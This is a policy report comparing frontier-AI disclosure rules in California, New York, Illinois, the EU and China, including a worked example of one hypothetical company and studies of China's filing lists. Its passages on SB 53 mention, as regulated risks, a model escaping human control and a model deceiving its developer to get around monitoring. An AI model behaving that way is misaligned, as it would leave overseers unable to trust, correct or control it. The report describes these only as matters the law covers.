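SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which it defines as a broad, adaptable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

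The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. If a company used 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the model would pass the 10²⁶ threshold during reinforcement learning.

A developer that crosses the threshold doesn't have to notify anyone. Large developers do have to publish a safety framework for their frontier models, so a company's first framework would suggest that it had begun training at this scale. If a company already has a framework, a new training run doesn't produce that evidence.

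The framework describes how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests against them, and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The developer must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The framework shows which capabilities the company considers dangerous, but not how close its latest model is to having them.

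SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Every report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control, and which kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

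A test release can be exempt from this duty because SB 53's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. China's rules cover an open beta because the public can use it.

China has no counterpart to California's reporting duty on the internal use of AI models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models in-house, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them. Developers don't have to state which benchmarks a model has passed, so the office could learn that a company considers its internal model safe without learning how capable it is.

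Developers report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. A sudden jump in ability isn't an incident by itself. The public will see only anonymised totals, in annual reports starting in January 2027.

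SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This gives the reports somewhat more weight than ordinary marketing, although the maximum penalty of $1 million is small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to rewrite parts of it. She signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law copies most of California's law, including the thresholds, the frameworks and the transparency reports.

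The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or having good reason to believe so. A new office in the state's financial regulator receives the reports and can write rules requiring further disclosures.

A large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company, its offices and its main owners. The developer renews it every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

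This list will be the nearest American equivalent of the CAC's. It will name companies rather than products, so readers won't be able to tell how many models a company has. But since only large frontier developers have to file, a company's presence on the list will normally mean that it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started to. An entry on the CAC's list doesn't indicate training on that scale, because small models can be listed too.

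Illinois followed in early July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the state the first to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), large developers must file yearly disclosure statements from January 2027, and frameworks and audits become compulsory a year later.

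The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit checks whether the developer followed the law and doesn't retest the model, but it should still make leaving an awkward result out of a transparency report riskier. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make many reports easier to compare at once.

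### Whether federal law has replaced the state laws

Federal law has not displaced any of these state laws, although the federal government has taken several steps in that direction. In January 2026 the Attorney General criticised a "patchwork" of state rules in a memo on an AI Litigation Task Force (Department of Justice, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). In April the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Colorado's law is of a different kind, and a ruling against it wouldn't by itself remove the duties in California, New York or Illinois.

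Congress is more likely to produce a replacement. The FRONTIER Act, which two House Republicans introduced in July, would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. That power would be closer to China's service filing than anything in current US law.

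President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process for giving the federal government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before their wider release, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The National Security Agency will administer classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The order explicitly creates no licensing or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

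American officials may learn more than the CAC does about the dangerous capabilities of a participating company's models, because they run benchmarks on frontier models, while the CAC's review is aimed mainly at content. But companies can decline to take part. The public also knows little about the process. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised its testing framework in August and still hadn't released it in September.

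### One model in China, the EU and California

Suppose a Chinese company called Cedar has revenue above $500 million, sells its models in China, Europe and California, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Staff at its San Francisco office use its models, so SB 53 plausibly covers it. How far California can regulate work done in China is untested. Cedar has already trained a frontier model and published a safety framework on its website.

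On 1 January Cedar approves and starts a training run that will use 5 × 10²⁴ operations a day. The run reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after 2 days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ after 20 days. It stops on 31 January, after 1.55 × 10²⁶ operations. Cedar knows on the first day that the run will pass the EU's threshold, so its notice to the Commission is due by 15 January, when training is about half finished. California requires no new report when the run passes 10²⁶ operations on 21 January, and Chinese law requires nothing.

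Cedar's engineers start using the model on 1 March. This internal use creates no filing duty in China under Article 2 of the Interim Measures. If Cedar assesses the catastrophic risk of using the model in-house and reports by calendar quarter, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary at the end of March. The EU requires no such quarterly report, but the AI Office already knows the model exists and can ask about it.

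Cedar wants to launch in all three places on 1 June. If the Chinese review takes two months, Cedar has to give the provincial office in China the confidential file and test accounts around 1 April. A five-month review would delay the Chinese launch to September, while the other two went ahead. During April and May, Chinese officials can question the model with its filters off, which neither the AI Office nor California's regulator routinely does.

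The public gets its first official information in June. Californians can read Cedar's transparency report on launch day, and Europeans can read the summary of its training content. The AI Office receives the full model report, possibly about three weeks late. Chinese readers get a row with the service's name and filing number, either from the provincial office or in a national notice around 10 July.

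On 1 September Cedar releases an upgrade that is much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The EU's Code requires an updated model report if the change materially undermines the company's earlier case that the risks are acceptable. If so, Cedar must finish the updated report before the release and give it to the AI Office within five business days. In California, Cedar must publish a new transparency report if the upgrade counts as a substantially modified model. In China, the upgrade would normally stay under the original entry, and the public would probably see no change. The CAC might learn of it through a change to the filing, but practice is unclear.

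| Month | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Nobody learns anything | The Commission learns that the model exists and will pass 10²⁵ operations | Nobody learns anything |
| February | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| March | Nothing | Nothing scheduled | The Office of Emergency Services gets a summary of risks from internal use |
| April–May | Officials get the confidential file and test the model | Nothing scheduled | Nothing scheduled |
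| June | The filing is complete, and a provincial list may show it | The AI Office gets the model report, and the public gets the training-content summary | The public gets a transparency report, and the state gets another internal-use summary |
| July | The national notice lists the service | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| August | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| September | The public entry probably stays the same, and the CAC may hear of a change | The AI Office gets an updated model report if the risks have changed enough | The public gets a new report if the upgrade is substantial, and the state gets a third internal-use summary |

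The Commission knows about the model four and a half months before launch, but at first it knows little more than the size of the training run. Chinese officials start two and a half months later but can learn much more by using the model. The public in all three places gets no official document about it before June.

If Cedar instead kept the model to itself, China would never require a filing, and the public would see nothing anywhere. California would still receive summaries of Cedar's internal-use assessments. It is less clear what would happen in Europe, because the Act mainly covers models placed on the EU market, and a company with no plan to sell there could argue that it did not have to notify anyone.

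The EU and California requirements also depend on the size of the training run. With 6 × 10²⁵ operations, Cedar would still have to notify the Commission, but SB 53 wouldn't apply. With 8 × 10²⁴, the EU would require only the basic documents for a general-purpose model, unless the Commission designated it. The Chinese filing would be the same in all three cases.

### The four questions side by side

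| Question | China's service filing | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers disclosure? | A public service that meets the public-opinion test | Passing 10²⁵ operations or designation, then placing the model on the EU market | For frontier models above 10²⁶ operations: deployment, internal use or an incident | As in California, plus developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state |
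| Who receives it? | Provincial offices and the CAC, with a short entry for the public | Mostly the AI Office, with a training-content summary for the public | The public for frameworks and transparency reports, the state for internal use and incidents | As in California, plus a public list of large developers |
| How fine is it? | Content tests and access to the model for officials, names and numbers for the public | Compute, design and evaluation results for officials, data sources for the public | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | As in California, plus company ownership |
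| When does it arrive? | Before launch for officials, usually after approval for the public | During training for the notice, around launch for the model report | At deployment, about every three months for internal use, and within 15 days for incidents | As in California, but within 72 hours for incidents |

Each regime gives a different group the best access to information about models. For an outsider who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack, the best first source is a Californian transparency report. The EU's AI Office is entitled to more detail than that report contains, but it generally can't share the detail because the AI Act protects confidential business information. The EU resembles China more than California here, since EU and Chinese officials receive much more information about a model than they publish.

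### What a transparency report adds

Suppose Cedar tests its June model on 50 simulated company networks and the model breaks into 10 of them, while the September upgrade breaks into 30. If Cedar published both results and described the test, readers would know that the upgrade succeeded three times as often on the same task. They would also know the exact release date of each version. China's public lists include neither test results nor exact release dates for any model.

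A much less detailed report might also comply, because SB 53 requires "summaries" of the assessments and results but sets no minimum level of detail. Cedar could write that it had assessed both versions for cyberattack risk, that neither had reached the threshold in its framework, and that one outside group had helped with the tests. Readers would not learn about the jump from 20% to 60%.

The developer also chooses the tests. If a rival reported that its model had broken into 45% of a different set of networks, nobody could tell from the two reports whether that model was better than Cedar's June model. The rival's networks might have been easier, or its testers might have given the model more time and better tools. A low score can also mean that the testers made little effort to bring out what the model can do.

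SB 53 lets developers redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Some redactions would serve a good purpose, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous, but they also remove the results that are most informative about the model.

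The required assessments also leave out most ordinary abilities. If a model became much better at mathematics or translation without getting closer to a catastrophic risk, the developer wouldn't have to report the improvement. Many developers do publish scores for such abilities in system cards, which are long technical documents released with a model. SB 53 accepts a system card as a transparency report if it contains the required information. The most useful number in a system card may therefore be one that the company published voluntarily and could leave out next time.

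Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less can leave out the risk summaries. Their reports need to include only the release date, languages, uses and similar facts, so they are not much more informative about capability than a Chinese entry.

### Where China asks for more

China is the only one of these jurisdictions where officials must test an ordinary public chatbot before it launches. In California, the developer tests its own model, publishes a summary and releases the model without needing approval. The EU's AI Office has strong powers, which it uses case by case. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model through an API or its source code if the provider's documents are insufficient or there is a systemic risk to investigate. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

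The Chinese test is mainly about content, but an official who has had a working account for two months doesn't need to trust the company's description as much as an official who has only a report.

China also covers far more companies. A start-up with a small legal chatbot has to file, whereas SB 53 leaves out any model trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer, however capable it is. Training compute is only a rough guide to capability, because better data and methods can produce a more capable model with less compute. California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but it can't extend the law to an individual model as the Commission can under the EU's rules. China's coverage is closer to the EU's, since the EU's basic duties apply to many models well below the systemic-risk threshold.

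The CAC's lists are also easier to search than California's disclosures. SB 53 requires each developer to publish its transparency report on its own website and doesn't create a central collection. A researcher who wants every report has to know which developers to check, and a company that wrongly believes it is below the threshold will have no report. New York's list should help, although it will leave out frontier developers below the revenue threshold.

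### Where China asks for less

The lack of published results is the most obvious weakness of the Chinese regime for outside readers. The CAC could publish a few lines from each file, such as the main functions and the refusal rates, without creating new duties for companies. Readers would still learn very little about dangerous capabilities, because the security assessment doesn't test for them. To match California's reports, China would have to change what companies measure as well as what the CAC publishes.

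Chinese law also doesn't require companies to report a model during development. The state may learn about a large training run in other ways, such as through its relationships with the company or its data centres, but not through the filing system. The EU's notice gives the Commission an early sign that a powerful model is coming, while California's internal-use summaries give the state repeated updates on how a company judges the risks of models it may never release. Neither the notice nor the summaries give the public any warning.

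All of these regimes have a weakness in how they handle new versions of a model, and China's is the worst because most new versions don't appear on its public lists. Under California's law, each developer decides in its own framework when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. If Cedar's framework counted only extra training, an upgrade that came from better tools or more thinking time might not qualify. The EU's Code is broader because it calls for an update when a change has undermined the earlier judgement about risk, and at least every six months for the most capable models.

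## Using the lists to judge the progress of rivals

Analysts outside China have copied the CAC's lists into spreadsheets to study the country's AI industry. They have learned a lot about which companies offer AI to the Chinese public, where they are based and what they sell. But the lists gave almost no warning of DeepSeek, the Hangzhou start-up whose models surprised much of the world in January 2025.

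### Two studies of the same records

The consultancy Trivium China collected 3,739 records in April 2025. Its *Seeking the next DeepSeek* divides them into 3,234 algorithm filings for deep synthesis and 505 entries from the newer lists of generative AI services. The 505 probably include service registrations, because the CAC had completed only 346 service filings by 31 March, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). A chatbot can appear on both kinds of list, so the records cover fewer than 3,739 separate products.

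Trivium then tried to pick out the companies doing advanced work. Its spreadsheet distinguishes tools for consumers from tools that other businesses can build on through an API. Trivium reasoned that a serious developer would normally sell to other businesses, and found 1,104 API tools from about 650 companies. This is a sensible but rough first filter, since a company can also sell other businesses a simple face-swapping engine.

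The number of entries per company was a worse guide. Alibaba had 66 and NetEase, a large internet company, had 37, while DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi chatbot, had three each. Companies with many apps and subsidiaries collect many entries, regardless of how good their models are.

Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, based her study of more than 6,000 records partly on Trivium's data, so the two sources aren't independent. She used the service filings and registrations to see who develops models and who only deploys them, and the deep-synthesis filings to see what the leading developers' products do. She left out recommendation algorithms.

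Both studies found that private companies dominate. Trivium linked about 22% of its records to the state, even counting companies in which a state investment fund held some shares. Qian found that state bodies mostly worked on narrow uses, including five medical assistants from public hospitals and seven customer-service assistants from state-controlled banks. The state's apparent role depends heavily on the list used. For example, China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, has three models in Qian's count and 41 tools in Trivium's.

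The company named in an entry may also have had help developing the model. Trivium cites state media reports that China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek helped the state oil company PetroChina develop its Kunlun model. PetroChina's entry is therefore weak evidence that its own engineers could train such a model.

The two studies seem to disagree about specialisation, largely because they define it differently. Trivium classed 54% of its records as general-purpose or foundational and concluded that Chinese companies were competing mainly over core technology. Qian concluded that most leading developers were building specialised products for particular markets, while a minority, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, concentrated on general text models. Trivium's 54% includes 1,114 tools for images, sound and video, which Qian treats as specialised. Without them, the share falls to 25% (939 of 3,739 records).

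Qian also argues that her data challenges the idea of a state-led Chinese sprint towards artificial general intelligence. The data partly supports this, since hundreds of companies are pursuing ordinary commercial products. But a secret state programme wouldn't have to file, and neither would a company training a much stronger model for its own researchers. Even a public race between leading developers would mostly produce new versions of existing models, which rarely get new entries. Qian acknowledges these gaps. Although her study is good evidence about China's consumer market, it is weak evidence about whether anyone in China is racing to build artificial general intelligence.

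Both studies found that about 80% of entries were in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu. Zhejiang had only 381 of Trivium's records, compared with Beijing's 1,060, although two of China's strongest developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have their headquarters in Zhejiang's capital, Hangzhou. A foreign official who ranked provinces by number of entries would therefore underrate Zhejiang.

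### How fast the lists have grown

The CAC's running totals are the easiest figures to take from the lists. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the total for December 2023. MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) give the year-end totals. An industry report, *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (2025), gives the totals for August 2025.

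| Date | Service filings so far | New filings per month since the row above | Service registrations so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | | | Cui |
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 20 | 105 | MLex |
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | 15 | | Xinhua |
| 31 August 2025 | 538 | 38 | 263 | *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 53 | 435 | MLex |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 40 | 598 | 钛媒体 |
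| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 64 | 955 | The CAC |

The total rose by 446 in 2025, or 148%, and by another 497 in the first ten months of 2026, or 66%. A journalist could accurately write either that growth had slowed, because the percentage fell, or that it had sped up, because the monthly average rose from 37 to 50.

Service registrations grew faster, by 120% in the first ten months of 2026. They made up 43% of new entries in 2025 and 51% in 2026 up to October. Trivium had predicted that the records would show competition moving from core models to applications. The growth in registrations fits that, because companies that register are using someone else's model. Trivium also expected new foundational tools to become less common. The totals don't show whether this has happened, because service filings cover everything from a general model to a tuned legal chatbot.

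The table also supports Qian's finding that deployments surged about three months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and newly developed models after about six months. The monthly rate of new filings more than doubled after March 2025 and kept rising until the end of the year. Companies that started work in February and spent a few months in review would produce roughly this pattern. The lists can therefore show a change in what companies are trying to do, though some months after it happens.

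### Why more entries don't mean better models

The number of service filings roughly quadrupled between the end of 2024 and October 2026, but this count doesn't measure how capable Chinese AI is. Each new entry adds one to the total, whether the model behind it is the best in the country or barely passed the security assessment.

The rate of filing also changes for reasons unrelated to engineering. Filings averaged about 30 a month from January to April 2026 and 60 a month in May and June. The enforcement campaign that began in April, faster reviews and seasonal delays are more plausible explanations than a sudden doubling in Chinese developers' productivity.

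Local governments also pay companies to file. According to Qian, dozens of cities in the five leading provinces offer one-off rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing, or about $71,500 to $715,000. Many local governments also give out vouchers for computing power. MiniMax, one of China's leading start-ups, reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing power to train its M1 model. The largest rewards would more than cover that. A company that only fine-tuned a small open-weight model would presumably spend far less and could profit from the reward alone.

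Hangzhou offers much more, 50 million yuan (about $7.1 million), for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens. That threshold is very low, so fairly ordinary models could qualify along with those from first-rate laboratories. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, 1,480 times the threshold.

Officials have their own reasons to want more entries. Beijing's municipal government announced in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) that the city had more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total. Qian warns that local governments treat such counts as a measure of innovation, although some entries may only show that a company chose the location for its subsidies.

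Many entries are for narrow products. The technology outlet TMTPost described an early round of 14 approvals that included a résumé editor from the recruitment site Zhaopin and a shopping site's question-answering bot. Tongji University's civil engineering college filed CivilGPT, a model for its own discipline. Such products may be useful, but more filings like these wouldn't show whether China's best model had improved.

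Names that sound impressive aren't much help in judging progress. Trivium found 971 records with "large model" (大模型) in the name and suspected that most were lightly tuned copies of models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama.

The lists also omit many models. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reported that Chinese organisations had released 1,509 large models by July 2025, nearly three times the number of services with a completed filing at the end of August. The 1,509 may include several versions of one model, and some were probably never meant for the mainland public. The filing count excludes internal systems, military systems and services sold only abroad, which could include some of the most capable systems.

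The industry report that gives the August 2025 filing totals uses them for the number of products, not their performance. For performance, it cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models on tests such as MMLU and HumanEval fell from 17.5% in 2023 to 0.3%. Part of that fall may have come from the tests becoming too easy for the best models, but the tests, unlike the filing totals, measured what the models could do.

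### What the lists revealed about DeepSeek

Exovera's company profile *DeepSeek (深度求索)* (2025) reports that the hedge fund High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in July 2023. DeepSeek published its technical report on V3 in December 2024. According to the encyclopedia article *DeepSeek (chatbot)*, the company released its phone app on 10 January 2025 and R1 on 20 January, and by 27 January the app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

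Neither Qian's article nor Trivium's gives the date of DeepSeek's service filing, though Trivium's spreadsheet has a column for approval dates. Qian found that Z.ai and MiniMax filed nearly a year before other start-ups, and that most of the remaining leading developers entered the system in mid-to-late 2024. DeepSeek needed a filing to lawfully offer its app to the mainland public in January 2025, so the CAC probably completed the filing in 2024. It had done so by 31 March 2025, because Xinhua lists DeepSeek among the services filed by then.

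DeepSeek's entry probably began with a model older than V3. A review takes at least two months, so even if the CAC completed the filing on the last day of 2024, DeepSeek must have submitted a model by the end of October. V3 and R1 then came under the same entry, as new versions normally do. The list of service filings therefore does not show the two releases that mattered most to foreign readers.

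At the end of 2024, DeepSeek's was one of 302 filed services on that list. A careful reader could have learned that a little-known company had a public chatbot and had probably trained its own model, and might also have found the link to High-Flyer by searching company records. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* adds that DeepSeek had reportedly bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. A young company with its own model, a rich parent and thousands of chips would have been worth watching.

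That is easier to see in hindsight. Exovera's profile is dated 31 January 2025, four days after DeepSeek reached the top of the app chart. Before then, a reader would have had to research hundreds of companies in the same way without knowing which one would matter.

Other sources gave better warning of DeepSeek's progress than the lists did. The V3 report compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and V3 did better in several areas, including mathematics and programming. The report came out at least 20 days before R1. Engineers were already comparing DeepSeek's programming ability with that of leading American models, and its product had been climbing a leaderboard affiliated with UC Berkeley, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Sudden Fame Strains Its Systems and Draws Attacks* (2025).

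Trivium argues that DeepSeek was closer to inevitable than anomalous, because so many Chinese companies were competing. Its records support the weaker claim that a reader who knew how many companies were trying to build general models would have been less surprised when one succeeded. The lists were useful for estimating the number of competitors, but not for predicting which would succeed. Trivium had the full data in April 2025 and thought that another DeepSeek might well be hidden in it, but didn't name one.

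### What competitors in China can learn

Chinese companies can use the lists to spot new entrants. Zhaopin's résumé editor passed in the same early round as a question-answering feature from Maimai, a professional networking site. Both companies serve job seekers, and each could see from the list that the other had permission to launch an AI feature. The round also included Xinyi Video, the first video model to pass. Its competitors could see that the CAC was now willing to clear video models, which may have mattered more to them than Xinyi Video itself.

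The lists can also help a start-up choose a market. Trivium found 203 tools for health, from companies including Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu, but only 11 for agriculture. Trivium used DeepSeek's model to categorise each record and then checked 500 of the labels, so the counts are approximate, but the difference is far too large to be a labelling error.

Phone makers get a more specific signal because the CAC announces on-device services separately. On 23 September 2026 it published three new ones, including "YOYO Claw", according to Yicai's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026). YOYO is the assistant on Honor's phones, so a rival could tell that Honor had clearance for a new on-device product. Moonshot AI's *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026) names an app called Kimi Claw. The shared word suggests the two products may be similar, but a rival would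 have to try both to find out.

Information from the lists is most valuable before a product launches. Apple's filing became public months before most customers could use the service. Once a product is out, a competitor can learn more by testing it for an afternoon than by reading its entry. Large companies can also ask their rivals' customers, suppliers and former employees, so the lists probably help smaller companies and entrants from other industries most.

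### What foreign companies and governments can learn

Readers abroad have fewer informal contacts in the industry than readers in China, so they gain more from the public lists. The lists give companies' Chinese names, the provinces where they filed and the broad types of product they offer. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*, a commentary on Trivium's spreadsheet, calls this visibility unprecedented, which is fair as a description of how many companies the lists cover. A foreign government would need other sources to find out whether a particular company is close to the frontier or has enough chips to stay there.

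Open weights are usually the best alternative. An outsider can download a model, give it any test and study it without the company's filters. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) describes widespread adoption of Chinese open-weight models worldwide, which means many people are already examining them. It also warns that the Chinese government's support for open-weight development might not last. If companies stopped releasing weights, foreign readers would lose this source but still have the lists, because filing is compulsory.

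Technical reports contain figures that no public entry has. DeepSeek reported that V3 had 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and that training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. For V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V3, the model that preceded the DeepSeek shock, was therefore probably below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for systemic risk and far below California's 10²⁶.

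But companies choose what to put in these reports. DeepSeek's cost figure for V3, $5.576 million, is based on a rental price of $2 per chip per hour and leaves out what the company spent buying chips, as the Stanford Cyber Policy Center points out. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores the company's public documents, gave DeepSeek zero for identifying its main public datasets.

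The CAC may know the answer from DeepSeek's application form, even if the public doesn't. But it may never have asked for the training compute, which DeepSeek published in a technical report that officials could also read.

Independent tests are better for comparing two companies, since the same tester can give both models the same questions. But they only cover models the tester can access, and developers may tune their models to do well on a popular test. MiniMax and Z.ai are both listed in Hong Kong, so they have to publish audited accounts. Investors can use these to see whether each company can afford its next large training run, which they can't learn from a benchmark or a filing number.

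| Source | What outsiders can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filing lists | Which companies have public services, what type and roughly when | No information on quality and little on new versions |
| Open weights | Almost anything a tester has time to check | Companies can keep their best models closed |
| Technical reports | Size, training methods and the company's own test results | The company decides what to include |
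| Independent tests | How different models do on the same tasks | Limited to models that testers can use |
| Stock-exchange documents | Revenue, spending and business risks | Only listed companies and those preparing to list |

The lists work best as an index to the other sources. A researcher can use them to find an unfamiliar company that has probably trained a model, then look for its weights, papers and test results. If there are none, the researcher can keep watching the company but has no good way to judge its model without trying the product.

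### What foreign companies reveal by filing

Foreign companies that file also give information to the Chinese state. Trivium found only 13 foreign multinationals in its data, accounting for 19 of the 3,739 records. IKEA filed a shopping assistant, HP filed a computer assistant, and GE Healthcare filed a tool that answered questions about equipment manuals. Of the 13, only the design company Canva filed a tool for other businesses to build on.

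All 19 appear to be algorithm filings, judging by the format of their numbers, so these companies probably went through the lighter procedure. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the 13, so the CAC would have learned very little from these filings about the most capable American models.

Some foreign companies have since gone through the full service filing. In November 2025, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) reported that Mercedes-Benz's virtual assistant had passed, making it the first large model from a foreign company approved in Beijing and one of the first in the country. Tesla appears in Qian's data but not in Trivium's, so its xBot filing in Shanghai probably came between April and November 2025, unless Trivium missed it.

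The Mercedes-Benz assistant uses Skylark, a model from ByteDance's Douyin. Mercedes-Benz presumably tuned the model, since the assistant went through a service filing rather than a registration. If so, the confidential file would cover the data Mercedes-Benz used for tuning, the questions it tested and how it filters answers. Officials could also try the assistant before customers did. They would learn about the company's plans for its cars in China but little about German AI, because the underlying model is Chinese.

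Tesla's file probably had similar limits. The known filing requirements would not make Tesla hand over its driving software to launch a customer-service bot.

If Reuters was right that Apple had trained its own model for China with Alibaba's help, Apple probably revealed more, because officials with an unfiltered test account could question the model directly. But Apple could limit what they learned by training a separate model for the Chinese market and leaving out anything it wanted to protect. Other foreign companies can do the same, or build on a Chinese model as Mercedes-Benz did.

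A foreign company also can't be sure how many officials will see its file. The Beijing government mentions reviews by several national authorities. Their staff must keep trade secrets confidential, but a foreign company can't easily check that they do. A company that thinks its model would be valuable to a Chinese competitor has a reason to stay out of the market or to offer a less advanced model there.

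### How much one entry should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a new entry should change a reader's beliefs. The reader starts with a probability that some claim is true, then estimates how likely the entry would be if the claim were true and if it were false. All the figures below are invented.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is about to launch its first public AI service. If it is, there is an 80% chance that its first filing will appear on the list this month. If it isn't, there is a 10% chance that a filing will appear anyway, perhaps because the company wants a subsidy. The filing appears. The new probability is:

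(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 77%

The entry is strong evidence because it is eight times as likely if the company is about to launch.

Now suppose that an established developer files another routine product, and the reader wants to know whether it has made a frontier advance. The reader again starts at 30%. A developer that had made an advance would probably put it into a model it had already filed, so the chance of a new filing this month is only 5%. Without an advance, the chance is 4%, because the company launches new products all the time. The new probability is:

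(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.04) = 0.015 / 0.043 ≈ 35%

For comparison, the table also includes an independent test, with an assumed 60% chance of a top score if the developer has made an advance and a 5% chance if it hasn't.

| Evidence | Claim | Before | If the evidence appears | If it doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's first filing | It is about to launch a public service | 30% | 77% | 9% |
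| A routine filing | The developer has made a frontier advance | 30% | 35% | 30% |
| A top score in an independent test | The developer has made a frontier advance | 30% | 84% | 15% |

Several routine filings in a row wouldn't be much stronger evidence of an advance than one. If a company files five products because a city has raised its subsidy, a reader who treated the filings as five independent hints of an advance would become far too confident.

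The last column matters for DeepSeek. The absence of a first filing could have been informative. But a reader who suspected in January 2025 that DeepSeek had made a major advance and checked the list of service filings for a new entry would have found none, even though R1 was out by January 20. That reader should have left their estimate of the probability of an advance at about 30%.

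## Judging whether the disclosure changes how rivals compete

A list of AI services can change how companies compete only if it changes what they believe about one another. A company that thinks it is slightly behind may shorten its safety tests to catch up, while one that thinks it is far ahead can take more time to test. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of this problem, but the models give different results on whether it helps for rivals to know more, and none of them deals with information as sparse as the CAC's lists.

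### A race with and without information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

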